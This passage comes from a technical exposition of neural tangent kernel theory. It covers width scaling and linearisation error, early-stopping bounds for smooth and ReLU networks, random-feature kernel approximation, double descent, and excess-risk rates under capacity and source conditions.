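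That last result requires the pairing. Without it, the untrained output also scales with α, so increasing α increases the initial errors too, and the convergence condition goes back to md ≫ n². Bartlett and colleagues describe their bounds as unchanged in this case, but the bound on the test gap contains a factor of α and grows with it.

### Why width alone is not enough

A wide network can also be far from its linearisation, depending on the factor in front of the sum over neurons. Suppose the factor is 1/√m, where m is the number of neurons, and every neuron's weights move by δ in whichever direction raises the output. The output then changes by about m · δ/√m = √m δ, so a change of 1 requires δ = 1/√m, or about 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. The second-order term is about √m δ² = 1/√m, which vanishes as the width grows.

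With a factor of 1/m, moving every neuron by δ changes the output by δ. To change the output by about 1, every neuron has to move by about 1, however many there are, and the second-order term is then also about 1.

The theorem's condition leads to the same conclusion. A factor of 1/m corresponds to α = α_0/√m in Bartlett and colleagues' formula. The condition requires α to be at least a constant times n/√(md). Substituting for α cancels m and leaves a lower bound on α_0 of order n/√d, so increasing the width does not help to satisfy the condition.

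Bartlett and colleagues also give a lower bound on how far the hidden weights move relative to their initial size, because the failure of the condition doesn't by itself prove that they move. With 1/√m scaling, this relative distance is at most of order √(n/(md)), which goes to zero as the width grows. With 1/m scaling and n ≥ d, it stays between constant multiples of √(d/n) and √(n/d), even in the limit of infinite width. These lower and upper bounds are far apart when there are many more examples than dimensions, and they leave the true size as an open problem.

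The infinite-width limit of a network with 1/m scaling is called the mean-field limit. It replaces the list of neurons with a probability distribution over neuron weights, and a partial differential equation describes how this distribution changes during training. Time is sped up by a factor of m to compensate for the smaller output factor. The tangent kernel at each moment is an average over the current distribution. For a short time, training resembles kernel descent with the initial kernel, but the kernel changes as the neurons move.

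For deep networks, Greg Yang and Edward Hu's maximal update parameterisation serves a similar purpose. It sets the initial weight sizes and learning rates layer by layer so that every hidden layer's features still change noticeably during training as the width grows. Bartlett and colleagues briefly mention networks whose tangent features are all zero at initialisation, so κ is zero and the first non-constant term of the Taylor expansion is quadratic.

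So a proof that wide networks stay near their linearisation concerns a particular scaling, and it does not establish whether the linearised network is a good predictor. Zhao (2026) similarly cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem about lazy training may explain why wide networks converge without explaining feature learning.

### Stopping early instead of assuming a positive eigenvalue

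Theorem 5.1 requires κ to be positive and not too small. If two training inputs nearly coincide, κ is close to zero and the condition fails, even when the regression function is easy to learn. A proof for early stopping uses the training time ηT in place of κ.

Such a proof needs a bound on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. In a two-layer network with fixed output weights, the Hessian is block diagonal, with one block a_r σ''(w_r·x) xxᵀ/√m for each neuron r. Its norm is that of the largest block. For inputs of length 1, this is at most the largest value of |a_r σ''| divided by √m, so a wide network has little curvature in any direction.

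In deep networks, changing one layer alters the signals that reach the others. For smooth activations, Zhou and colleagues prove that if no layer has moved more than R from its start, the norm of the Hessian is at most

C^L (R + 1) √(log(m/δ)/m)

for every input at once, except with a small probability controlled by δ. Here L is the number of hidden layers and C depends on the activation. The logarithm comes from the largest of the m Gaussian output weights. The factor R comes from the symmetric start: the earlier layers' derivatives are zero at first and grow at most in proportion to how far the weights have moved.

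We still need to bound how far the weights move. Under gradient flow, they move at speed ‖∇L_S‖, and the empirical risk falls at rate ‖∇L_S‖². If the network's output starts at zero and the labels lie between −1 and 1, the initial risk is at most ½, so the integral of ‖∇L_S‖² over time can't exceed ½. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared distance between the weights at time t and their initial values is at most t/2. This bound holds for any differentiable model, with no condition on eigenvalues.

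Gradient descent takes finite steps and could overshoot, so Zhou and colleagues prove the corresponding bound by induction. As long as the weights are near the start, the curvature bound makes the loss almost convex along their path, which keeps them there for one more step. After k steps, the squared distance from the start is at most 4ηk, and the loss has never increased. In their small experiment on synthetic data, the squared distance grew roughly linearly after a brief initial phase.

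The linearisation error now follows from Taylor's theorem. The distance R is of order √(ηT), the curvature is of order R/√m, and the error is at most half the curvature times R². Leaving out logarithms and the dependence on depth, this gives an error of (ηT)^(3/2)/√m, or

(ηT)³/m

after squaring.

For early stopping, this bound on the movement is tighter than the one in Theorem 5.1. With labels of size 1, that theorem bounds the squared distance by 4/λ_min, which is at least 4n if K_m(x, x) is at most 1. Zhou and colleagues consider training times only up to about n/log n, where the bound 4ηT is smaller.

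The trajectory gap is larger by another factor of ηT. By the end of training, the tangent features have changed by about the curvature times the distance the weights have moved, or ηT/√m. An error of that size in every update, accumulated over a time ηT, adds up to (ηT)²/√m. Squaring gives (ηT)⁴/m, which is the order of Zhou and colleagues' bound. The updates also use the real network's training errors instead of the linearised network's, but this matters less because gradient descent keeps correcting errors in the predictions.

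### Why ReLU networks get a weaker bound

ReLU has no second derivative at zero, and its first derivative jumps from 0 to 1 there. The Jacobian then has no finite Lipschitz constant, so neither Theorem 5.1 nor the Hessian argument applies. For deep ReLU networks, Zhou and colleagues obtain a squared linearisation error of

(ηT)^(4/3)/m^(1/3),

times L^(14/3). The corresponding trajectory gap is (ηT)^(7/3)/m^(1/3), with the same dependence on depth. For stochastic gradient descent they bound the largest difference at any input instead of the mean squared one, and the power of ηT in the trajectory gap rises to 10/3.

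For two layers, we can explain these powers of width and time by counting the neurons that switch on or off. For a fixed input x of length 1, a ReLU neuron is linear in its weights until it switches, so a neuron that doesn't switch adds nothing to the linearisation error. A neuron that does switch adds at most 1/√m times the distance its weights have moved.

Before training, w_r·x is a standard Gaussian number, so about 0.8mδ neurons lie within δ of switching. In the worst case, all the movement goes into these neurons, each moving by about δ. Leaving out constants, the total squared distance is mδ³. A budget of R² therefore allows δ = (R²/m)^(1/3), and the error is

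(1/√m) · mδ · δ = R^(4/3)/m^(1/6).

Squaring and setting R² = ηT gives (ηT)^(4/3)/m^(1/3), as in the deep bound.

With a smooth activation, a neuron that moves by δ_r adds an error of about δ_r²/√m. These errors add up to about R²/√m however the movement is divided among the neurons.

ReLU's disadvantage thus comes from the possibility that the movement concentrates on neurons about to switch. If instead every neuron moves by R/√m, only about R√m of them switch, and the error is R²/√m again. For two layers with output weights of ±1, the movement cannot concentrate this way, because each neuron's gradient has length at most 1/√m and so no neuron moves further than ηT/√m. The same count then gives a squared error of order (ηT)⁴/m, which has a better dependence on width. Zhou and colleagues' lemmas for deep ReLU networks bound each layer's movement only as a whole, so they do not rule out the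 concentrated case. The slow rate in m may therefore be due more to the proof than to ReLU networks themselves.

The two rates require very different network widths. With ηT = 10 and a target of 0.01 for the squared linearisation error, (ηT)³/m requires 100,000 neurons per layer and (ηT)^(4/3)/m^(1/3) requires 10 billion, before constants. The ReLU bound scales better with depth, because its factor L^(14/3) is polynomial, while the factor C^L for smooth activations is exponential.

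### How the step fails

Any bound that grows with ηT becomes too large to be useful if training runs long enough. For a million neurons, (ηT)³/m reaches 1 at ηT = 100. Sometimes the weights have in fact moved far by then. To fit the labels exactly, the linearised network's weights must move a squared distance of yᵀG⁻¹y, where G is the kernel matrix. For two inputs with the labels (1, −1), this distance rises from 3.78 when the inputs are 60 degrees apart to 91 when they are 6 degrees apart. Noise often gives neighbouring inputs different labels, so fitting it exactly moves the weights much further than fitting a smooth function.

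A small output scale can prevent the network from fitting the data. Suppose the label in the one-weight example is −1 instead of 1. The condition is again α > 4, and the linearised model fits the point for any α. But the network's output α(θ + θ²/2) can't go below −α/2, which it reaches at θ = −1. With α = 1, gradient flow slows as θ approaches −1, where the derivative vanishes, and the prediction settles at −0.5. The network can reach the label only if α is at least 2, so the theorem's threshold is too high by a factor of two in this example.

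Gradient descent with large steps can fail to converge even where the theorem's condition holds, because the theorem is about gradient flow. In the example with label 1, setting α = 10 makes the kernel at the training point start at 100, and each step multiplies the linearised model's error by 1 − 100η. With η = 0.018 this multiplier is −0.8, so the error alternates in sign and shrinks to zero. For the full model, the kernel at the solution is 120, so the multiplier there is −1.16, and gradient descent ends up alternating between predictions of about 2.4 and −0.8. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by capping the step size, at 1/5 for gradient descent on deep ReLU networks and at a constant that shrinks exponentially with depth for smooth ones. Scaling the output by α multiplies the kernel by α², so the largest stable step shrinks like 1/α².

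The loss also matters. Under squared loss, the weights can converge to finite values. The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yf)), common in classification with labels ±1, is positive at every finite output, so training on data that the model can separate keeps increasing the size of the outputs, and the weights eventually leave any fixed ball around their starting point. In the one-weight example with y = 1, θ grows without limit. The prediction at x = 2 is at first twice the prediction at x = 1, as in the linearised model, but the ratio approaches four as the squared term dominates. A larger α delays this, because the output grows only logarithmically with time and θ therefore takes a time exponential in α to reach 1.

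## Passing from random features to the limiting kernel

The last gap that depends on width is the kernel gap, between g^m_T, which kernel descent produces with the random kernel K_m, and g_T, which it produces with the limit K. To bound it, we need to know how close K_m is to K and how much a change of kernel alters the predictions.

### How fast K_m approaches K

In a two-layer network, K_m is a Monte Carlo average over independent neurons, so its error at a fixed pair of inputs is of order 1/√m. But kernel descent uses K_m at every pair of training inputs and at every new input, so the proof needs a bound on the largest error over all pairs, ‖K_m − K‖_∞.

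The usual method is to place a fine grid on the unit sphere, bound the error at every pair of grid points, and check that the kernels change little between neighbouring points. A grid with spacing h has roughly (1/h)^d points. The probability that an average of m bounded terms differs from its mean by more than t falls like exp(−mt²), up to constants, so for the bound to hold at all grid pairs at once, t must be of order √(d log(1/h)/m). The largest error is therefore bigger than the error at a single pair by a factor of about √(d log(1/h)).

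For deep networks with smooth activations, Zhou and colleagues split K_m into one part per layer. Each part is a product of two factors: the inner product of the two inputs' signals on entering the layer, and the inner product of the derivatives that come back to it from the output. They bound the error in both factors and obtain, for all layers and all pairs of inputs at once, an error of order

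C^L √(d/m) log m.

The bound for deep ReLU networks shrinks much more slowly with width. Zhou and colleagues prove that the error is at most of order √(dL)/m^(1/6) when m is at least of order dL³. Reducing the kernel error tenfold takes 100 times as many neurons at the rate 1/√m and a million times as many at the rate m^(−1/6).

ReLU makes the grid argument harder because its derivative jumps, which makes K_m jump whenever an input crosses the boundary where a neuron switches on. For two layers, a different argument still gives the faster rate. The hidden-weight part of K_m is x·x' times the fraction of neurons active on both inputs, and the weights that make a neuron active on both form an intersection of two half-spaces. Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory, which bounds errors in the frequencies of many events at once, gives a largest error of order √(d/m) over all such intersections. The exponent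 1/6 may therefore come from the technique used in the deep proof, though the two-layer argument does not settle the deep case.

### How a change of kernel changes the predictions

Suppose two kernels K_1 and K_2 differ by at most ε at every pair of inputs and neither exceeds F, where F ≥ 1. Run kernel descent with each of them from zero, on the same data, with η ≤ 1/F and ηT ≥ 1. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two predictions then differ, at any input, by at most

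3F(ηT)² ε.

The proof begins with the training inputs. Let D_k be the vector of differences between the two predictors at these inputs after k steps, let r_k be the vector of labels minus the second predictor's values, and let G_1 and G_2 be the two kernel matrices. Subtracting one update from the other gives

D_{k+1} = (I − ηG_1/n) D_k + (η/n)(G_1 − G_2) r_k.

The eigenvalues of G_1/n lie between 0 and F, so multiplying by I − ηG_1/n cannot lengthen D_k. The other term has length at most ηε√n, because the entries of G_1 − G_2 are at most ε and the root mean square training error never exceeds its initial value, which is at most 1. After k steps, the two predictors therefore differ by at most ηkε in root mean square over the training inputs.

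At a new input, the difference grows in each step by at most

η(F · ηkε + ε).

The first part comes from the difference in training errors, and the second from applying different kernels to the same errors. Summing over T steps gives at most ½F(ηT)²ε + ηTε, which is within the stated bound. The first term is quadratic in ηT because the training errors drift apart over time, and the effect of that drift on the new prediction also accumulates over time.

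Inserting the kernel errors and squaring bounds the kernel gap by

(ηT)⁴ d/m

for smooth activations, and by (ηT)⁴ dL/m^(1/3) for deep ReLU networks, leaving out constants, logarithms and the factor C^L.

Two of the four powers of ηT are avoidable. The lemma bounds the difference at the worst input, but the excess risk depends only on the mean-square difference over inputs. On the training inputs, the root-mean-square difference is at most ηTε. To extend this bound to new inputs, we can separate out the part of the difference that comes from the vectors D_k. This part belongs to the RKHS of K_1, and tracking the eigenvalues of G_1 in the recursion shows that its norm is at most (ηT)^(3/2) ε.

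The remaining step is a bound from Zhou and colleagues' proof for the trajectory gap. For training times up to about n/log n, a function's mean square on new inputs is at most a constant times the sum of its mean square on the training inputs and its squared RKHS norm divided by ηT. For the kernel gap, both terms are of order (ηT)²ε², so the squared gap is of order (ηT)²d/m for smooth activations. This improvement alone would not allow a narrower network, because the bound on the trajectory gap is still (ηT)⁴/m.

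### Comparing the kernels relative to the regularisation

Even the improved bound gives an error of size ε the same weight in every direction, but regularised least squares is less sensitive to errors in directions with larger eigenvalues. With a ridge penalty of λ = 0.01, a direction with eigenvalue 1 keeps 99.0% of its unregularised fit. If K_m has eigenvalue 1.1 there instead, it keeps 99.1%. A direction with eigenvalue 0.0001 keeps 1.0%, and doubling that eigenvalue increases the share to only 2.0%. K_m therefore only needs to match K to within a small fraction of μ + λ in a direction with eigenvalue μ.

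*Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* uses this idea for ridge regression on m random features. Rudi and Rosasco's basic theorem makes four assumptions:

- The kernel is an average K(x, x') = E[ψ(x, w)ψ(x', w)] over a random w, and the features come from m independent draws of w.
- The function ψ is continuous, and its absolute value never exceeds a constant κ ≥ 1.
- The labels are bounded.
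- Some function f_H in the RKHS attains the lowest risk possible there. If the regression function belongs to the RKHS, then f_H = f_ρ.

Take λ = 1/√n and

m = c_0 √n log(108κ²√n/δ)

features, where c_0 does not depend on n or δ. For large enough n, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk then exceeds that of f_H by at most a constant times log²(18/δ)/√n. Ridge regression with the full kernel has the same guarantee, and no method can improve on the rate n^(−1/2) in the worst case under these assumptions. A bound that Rahimi and Recht proved in 2009, for other loss functions as well, needed a number of features proportional to n for the same rate.

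The number of features needed depends on how large each one's contribution can be. The operator belonging to K_m is an average of m independent operators, one per feature. Dividing each direction by √(μ + λ) puts errors on the scale that matters for ridge regression. This enlarges no direction by more than a factor of 1/√λ, so each rescaled operator has size at most κ²/λ. Their average is close to its mean once m exceeds κ²/λ times a logarithmic factor, which is of order √n log n when λ = 1/√n.

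Faster rates sometimes need more features. Rudi and Rosasco's second theorem involves the capacity exponent γ and the source exponent β, which is ½ for a regression function that is merely in the RKHS and larger for smoother ones. For n = 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms, it gives:

| β | γ | Excess risk | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1 | n^(−1/2) = 0.01 | n^(1/2) = 100 |
| 1 | 1 | n^(−2/3) = 0.002 | n^(2/3) = 464 |
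| 1 | 0 | n^(−1) = 0.0001 | n^(1/2) = 100 |
| ½ | 0 | n^(−1) = 0.0001 | n = 10,000 |

In the last row the best penalty is λ = 1/n, so 1/λ equals the sample size. Rudi and Rosasco show that sampling important features more often can reduce the number of features needed to a constant times a logarithm. However, the sampling probabilities depend on the distribution of the inputs, which is unknown when a network's initial weights are drawn.

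The theorem does not apply directly to a trained ReLU network because the tangent features are discontinuous where a neuron switches on, Gaussian weights make the output-weight features unbounded, and each neuron supplies d + 1 tangent features. Nguyen and Mücke (2026), in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks*, allow several features per random draw and gradient descent in place of ridge regression, a setting that suits two-layer networks with smooth activations. They find that order d√n draws are sufficient.

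Misiakiewicz and Montanari also make a relative comparison for tangent features. They explain that bounding K_m − K directly gives poor results because the eigenvalues of K lie on several widely separated scales. They instead multiply the finite-width kernel matrix on both sides by the inverse square root of the limiting one and measure how far the product is from the identity. When only the hidden weights supply features, the distance is of order

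√((n + d)/(md)),

apart from logarithms, as long as the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix stays above a fixed constant. This makes the number of weights md the relevant quantity. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, m only has to be well above 101, up to logarithmic factors.

### What the two methods require at n = 10,000

Consider n = 10,000 examples and a training time of ηT = √n = 100, which corresponds to λ = 0.01. Suppose the squared kernel gap should be at most 0.01, the same size as n^(−1/2). Leaving out constants and the dimension, the arguments require:

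| Argument | Requirement | Neurons or features |
|---|---|---|
| Difference at the worst input | m = (ηT)⁴/0.01 | 10^10 |
| Mean squared difference | m = (ηT)²/0.01 | 10^6 |
| Relative comparison | m = √n times a logarithm | About 1,200 |

The logarithm is 11.6 for κ = 1 and δ = 0.1. With the m^(−1/6) rate for deep ReLU networks, the worst-input argument would require 10^30 neurons.

Including constants does not close the gap between 10^10 and 1,200. In a lemma that Zhou and colleagues take from earlier work on random features, the operators K_m + λI and K + λI are comparable to within a factor of two once m is at least (9κ²/λ) log(m/δ), which is about 10,400 features in the example. The lemma is only one step of the full statistical proof, but the 10^10 figure leaves out its own constants.

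The relative comparison needs fewer features partly because it only has to make g^m_T and g_T about equally accurate, not nearly equal.

A small experiment by Zhou and colleagues does not suggest that billions of neurons are necessary. They trained smooth networks of width 64 to 512 on a quadratic function of five-dimensional inputs and compared them with descent under the limiting kernel. The squared difference between the predictions was smaller for wider networks. After a short initial phase, it also decreased during training, whereas the bound grows with the fourth power of the training time.

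Rudi and Rosasco note that they have no lower bound on the number of features, so they checked their predictions by simulation. For samples of 1,000 to 10,000 points, they counted how many features brought the excess risk within 5% of that of the full kernel method. Their theory predicted that this number would grow like n^(1/3) in one setting and √n in the other, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the counts agreed to within one standard deviation over 100 repetitions. The simulation used features well matched to the input distribution, so it does not test the larger numbers predicted for ordinary sampling.

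Nguyen and Mücke choose the number of features, m, from the data. They increase m until (log n)/m is no larger than the estimated effective dimension divided by n, so that the error from having finitely many features is no larger than the statistical error. In simulations with Gaussian-kernel features, this rule usually stopped near d√n features, and the test error levelled off beyond that. For their synthetic data, with 1,000 points in three dimensions, d√n is about 95.

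For trained networks, their theorem replaces log n with its eighth power, which is about 50 million at n = 10,000. If the unspecified constant in the rule is 1, the condition therefore requires at least 50 million neurons, but the rule only tries widths up to n. The estimated effective dimension can't exceed n either. The simulations support using a modest number of random features, but the theorem for networks is far from practical at ordinary sample sizes.

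### When there are about as many features as examples

Upper bounds do not say what the error actually is. For inputs spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere, Misiakiewicz and Montanari give exact limits for random-feature ridge regression with a small or zero penalty. Write R(n, m) for the excess risk with n examples and m features. If n and m are far apart and neither is close to a whole power of d, then

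R(n, m) ≈ max{R(n, ∞), R(∞, m)}.

The first entry is the error of the limiting kernel method with n examples, and the second is the error of the best fit with m features. When m is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the features can represent only the part of the regression function that is a polynomial of degree ℓ. Likewise, the kernel method can learn only that part when n is in the same range. Adding features therefore neither lowers nor raises the error once m is well above n.

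This is consistent with Rudi and Rosasco's result that about √n log n features are enough, because their theorem describes a fixed kernel and regression function as n grows, whereas in the high-dimensional limit the problem becomes harder along with n. Take d = 100 and n = d^2.5 = 100,000. The limiting kernel method can learn quadratic functions, which form a space of about 5,000 dimensions. But √n log n is about 4,000 (before the constant c_0), which is too few features to span that space. The constant in Rudi and Rosasco's bound depends on the RKHS norm of the regression function. For a purely quadratic function of typical size 1, the squared norm is of order d² = 10,000. Dividing by √n ≈ 316 gives about 32, so the bound guarantees nothing for a function whose mean square is 1.

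These limits leave out the case where m is close to n. Mei and Montanari (2019), whose formulas the lectures reproduce, let m, n and d grow in fixed proportions. With a very small ridge penalty, the test error falls as features are added, rises to a peak at m = n, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. The lectures illustrate it with ReLU features, n = 3d, and labels that are an exact linear function of the inputs, so the peak does not require noisy labels. The part of the labels that the random features can't represent has an effect similar to that of noise.

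The peak comes from very small singular values. Let s be a singular value of the training feature matrix divided by √n, so that s² is an eigenvalue of G/n. To fit the labels exactly, least squares multiplies their component in the corresponding singular direction by 1/s. The resulting coefficient applies to a combination of features that is tiny on the training inputs but usually larger on new ones, so predictions on new inputs can be far off.

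When m is close to n, such combinations are unavoidable. The highly non-linear part of the features behaves like a matrix of independent noise, whose smallest singular value is roughly proportional to |√m − √n|. For n = 10,000, this difference is 41 at m = 20,000 and only 0.5 at m = 10,100. When m is much larger than n, the non-linear part adds nearly the same positive amount to every eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. This acts as a built-in ridge penalty, so even a predictor that fits the training labels exactly can predict well.

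An explicit ridge penalty replaces the factor 1/s by

s/(s² + λ),

which is never more than 1/(2√λ). With λ = 0.01 the limit is 5. A direction with s = 0.001 then has the factor 0.1 instead of 1,000, while at s = 1 the factor only falls from 1 to 0.99. Once λ is well above the smallest values of s², the near-zero singular values at m = n no longer matter, and the peak disappears.

Early stopping also limits the factor to at most √(ηT), which is 10 for ηT = 100. As a result, g^m_T does not have the sharp peak of an unregularised fit.

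## Bounding the excess risk of kernel least squares

The statistical gap between g_T and the regression function f_ρ depends on how fast the kernel method fits f_ρ and how much noise it fits in the same time, but not on the network's width.

### The capacity and source exponents

The kernel's integral operator takes f to E[K(·, x) f(x)]. Its eigenfunctions Φ_1, Φ_2, … are the functions it only rescales, and the scaling factors are the eigenvalues μ_1 ≥ μ_2 ≥ …. The eigenfunctions are orthogonal and have mean square 1, so we can write f_ρ as Σ_i c_i Φ_i.

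Kernel gradient descent on the whole distribution ρ, instead of n examples, would fit a fraction 1 − (1 − ημ_i)^T of c_i. This fraction is close to 1 if μ_i is well above 1/(ηT) and close to 0 if μ_i is well below it.

At λ = 1/(ηT), the effective dimension N(λ) = Σ_i μ_i/(μ_i + λ) is therefore roughly the number of directions that training has fitted. The capacity exponent γ limits how fast this number grows as λ shrinks, since N(λ) is at most a constant times λ^(−γ) for every positive λ. Any kernel with K(x, x) ≤ 1 satisfies this with γ = 1, because the eigenvalues add up to E[K(x, x)] and each term of N(λ) is at most μ_i/λ. A kernel with finitely many non-zero eigenvalues has γ = 0. For γ between 0 and 1, eigenvalues that decay like i^(−1/γ) give the exponent γ. With μ_i = 1/i², for instance, γ is ½, and training 100 times as long, which lowers λ from 0.01 to 0.0001, raises the effective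 dimension about tenfold, from 15 to 157.

The source exponent β describes the regression function. It requires that

Σ_i c_i²/μ_i^(2β) ≤ B²

for some constant B. This limits how much of f_ρ lies in directions that the kernel learns slowly, and a larger β makes the limit stricter. At β = ½ the sum is the squared RKHS norm of f_ρ, so f_ρ belongs to the RKHS. For β below ½ it may lie outside.

The exponent β measures smoothness relative to a kernel. For example, if a function has c_i = 1/i² and the kernel has μ_i = 1/i², the sum is finite for any β below ¾, and the function is inside the RKHS. With a smoother kernel that has the same eigenfunctions but μ_i = 1/i⁴, the sum is finite only for β below ⅜, so the same function is outside the RKHS.

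### Balancing approximation error against variance

After a training time ηT, the unfitted part of c_i is at most |c_i| exp(−μ_i ηT). To bound the sum of the squares, multiply and divide each term by μ_i^(2β). The source condition then gives at most B² times the largest value of μ^(2β) exp(−2μηT), which occurs at μ = β/(ηT). The mean squared approximation error is therefore at most

B² (β/(e ηT))^(2β),

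which is of order (ηT)^(−2β).

The error from label noise instead grows with ηT. Since the labels lie between −1 and 1, their noise has variance at most 1, and averaging over n examples reduces this to at most 1/n in each direction. The predictor fits about N(1/(ηT)) directions and picks up noise in each, so its variance is of order (ηT)^γ/n.

Longer training reduces the approximation error and increases the variance. Setting the two equal gives

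ηT = n^(1/(2β+γ)) and an excess risk of order n^(−2β/(2β+γ)).

For n = 10,000 and β = ½, γ = 1, the training time is 100 and the excess risk is of order 0.01. For β = 1 and γ = ½ they are about 40 and 0.0006. The sum of the two errors, constants aside, shows what a wrong stopping time costs:

| Training time ηT | β = ½, γ = 1 | β = 1, γ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.0103 |
| 40 | 0.029 | 0.0013 |
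| 100 | 0.020 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000 | 0.101 | 0.0032 |

Stopping at 100 instead of 40 does no harm when β = 1 and γ = ½. Balancing the errors gives the right order of magnitude but not the exact minimum. Training for too long also does less harm in this case, because the variance grows only like the square root of ηT.

This derivation ignored the difference between the sample and the distribution. For real samples, and training times up to about n/log n, Zhou and colleagues use the bound

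(ηT)^(−2β) + [(ηT)^γ + (ηT)^(1−2β)]/n + ηT/n²,

with logarithmic factors on everything but the first term. The term (ηT)^(1−2β)/n matters for targets outside the RKHS, because a predictor close to such a target can have a squared RKHS norm of order (ηT)^(1−2β). It is smaller than the variance (ηT)^γ/n exactly when 2β + γ is above 1. The same condition keeps the balancing time n^(1/(2β+γ)) below n. Nguyen and Mücke call problems that satisfy it "easy learning" problems. When it fails, the bound is still valid, but the best permitted training time is about n and the rate is only about n^(−2β).

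A smoother kernel does not improve the rate. Replacing every μ_i by μ_i² halves both β and γ, which leaves 2β/(2β + γ) unchanged. It also halves 2β + γ, so training takes longer and the condition may fail. In the earlier example, 2β + γ can be almost 2 with μ_i = 1/i², but it stays below 1 with μ_i = 1/i⁴, so the condition fails.

Ridge regression gives the same rate with λ = n^(−1/(2β+γ)) if β is at most 1. Ridge leaves a fraction λ/(μ + λ) of each coefficient unfitted, which is about λ/μ for large μ. The squared approximation error therefore never falls faster than λ², however smooth the target. Early stopping has no such limit, because the unfitted fraction falls exponentially with μ.

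Stochastic gradient descent needs the same training time ηT as full gradient descent but smaller steps, because gradient noise adds an error of about η. For β = ½ and γ = 1, Zhou and colleagues choose η of order 1/√n and T of order n. With 10,000 examples, stochastic gradient descent takes about 10,000 steps of size 0.01, each using one example. Full gradient descent takes only about 100 steps, but each uses all 10,000 examples, so it computes about 100 times as many per-example gradients.

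The rate n^(−2β/(2β+γ)) is minimax-optimal up to logarithms, meaning that every method has an excess risk of at least this order on some distribution with the same exponents and constants. Li, Zhang and Lin (2023) point out in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly* that the lower bound also requires eigenvalues that decay no faster than i^(−1/γ). Minimax optimality concerns the worst case in a class of problems defined by the kernel, so another method can do much better on a particular problem in that class.

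### How smooth the target must be for a ReLU network

For inputs spread uniformly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, the eigenfunctions of the tangent kernel are spherical harmonics, which are polynomials that play the part of sines and cosines on the sphere. *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) shows that the eigenvalue for harmonics of degree k decays like k^(−d) in a two-layer ReLU network. There are about k^(d−1) harmonics of degree up to k, so the i-th eigenvalue overall has degree k ≈ i^(1/(d−1)) and

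μ_i ≈ i^(−d/(d−1)).

The capacity exponent is therefore γ = (d − 1)/d, which approaches 1 as d grows.

The same decay determines what β = ½ requires. Differentiating a harmonic of degree k multiplies its size by about k. The squared RKHS norm weights the squared coefficients at degree k by 1/μ, or k^d, which is equivalent to taking d/2 derivatives before squaring. In *Beyond ReLU*, Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025) confirm that for ReLU networks with biases, the RKHS is, at every depth, the Sobolev space of order d/2, which roughly consists of the functions whose first d/2 derivatives have finite mean square. If only the output layer is trained, the eigenvalues decay like k^(−d−2), and membership in the RKHS requires one more derivative.

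A function with t derivatives in this sense has β = t/d. Substituting into the rate gives n^(−2t/(2t+d−1)), and the condition 2β + γ > 1 reduces to t > ½. For n = 10,000 and constants aside:

| Input dimension d | γ | Derivatives for β = ½ | Excess risk if β = ½ | Excess risk with 2 derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 1.5 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 50 | 0.010 | 0.70 |
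| 3,072 | 0.9997 | 1,536 | 0.010 | 0.99 |

The last row uses the input dimension of a 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph. The guarantee for β = ½ barely changes with the dimension, but only because the assumption becomes far stricter. If the number of derivatives is held fixed, the guarantee is nearly useless by 100 dimensions. Low-degree polynomials avoid this problem because they have derivatives of every order, and in high dimension they are nearly all that the kernel can learn.

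Two-layer ReLU networks without biases cannot learn harmonics of odd degree 3 or higher, and neither can their kernels. This is because σ(t) − σ(−t) = t, which makes f_W(x) − f_W(−x) linear in x for any weights. The kernel's eigenvalues at those degrees are zero, so a target with such a component has no positive β. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) shows that adding biases removes this restriction.

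The bounds on the width-dependent gaps require fewer neurons for smooth activations, but these activations can make the source condition much harder to satisfy. Zhou and colleagues give the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent as examples for their theorem on smooth networks. According to Holzmüller and Schölpple, the RKHS of such an infinitely smooth activation lies inside every Sobolev space, because the eigenvalues decay faster than any power of k. A target with only finitely many derivatives then fails the source condition for every positive β, so for uniform inputs on the sphere the optimal rate applies only to infinitely differentiable targets.

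An activation with limited smoothness avoids this. For example, a bounded function whose third derivative jumps at zero could still satisfy Zhou and colleagues' assumptions, and β = ½ would then require d/2 + 2 derivatives.

### Training until the labels are fitted exactly

If the labels contain no noise, longer training only reduces the error from unfitted directions. With noise, the variance (ηT)^γ/n also keeps growing. For d = 3 and n = 10,000, the variance is 0.004 times the noise variance at the optimal training time of about 250, 0.2 times at 100,000, and equal to it at a million.

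Li and colleagues turn this estimate into a lower bound. They prove that the variance of ridge regression is of order σ²λ^(−γ)/n, where σ² is the noise variance, for penalties λ almost as small as n^(−1/γ). With penalties that small, the variance barely decreases as n grows. Reducing the penalty to zero can only increase the variance, so for any ε > 0, the mean squared error of an exact fit is at least a constant times σ²n^(−ε) once n is large enough. The result applies to kernels with power-law eigenvalues in a fixed dimension, under some regularity conditions. A corollary extends it to very wide two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence on inputs from the sphere.

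Holzmüller and Schölpple note that, for kernels whose RKHS is a Sobolev space, earlier results rule out an error that tends to zero, even one that falls more slowly than every power of n. These kernels include the tangent kernels of ReLU networks with biases.

The one-dimensional case shows why more data does not help. In one dimension, fitting the labels exactly with the two-layer ReLU tangent kernel is approximately linear interpolation, according to the survey *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024). At a fraction u of the way between two neighbouring inputs, the prediction contains (1 − u) times one label's noise plus u times the other's, with variance ((1 − u)² + u²)σ². Averaged over u, this is ⅔σ². A denser sample moves the neighbours closer together but doesn't reduce the noise in their labels, so the excess risk stays near σ²/3.

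### When fitting the noise is harmless

Some kernels can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well. One example is an ordinary kernel plus a very narrow spike of height nλ, which contributes to K(x, x') only when x and x' nearly coincide. The spike changes the kernel matrix from G to G + nλI, so the coefficients of the exact fit are those of ridge regression. Away from the training inputs the spike contributes nothing, so the predictions also match those of ridge regression. At each training input, the spike adds the difference between the noisy label and the ridge prediction.

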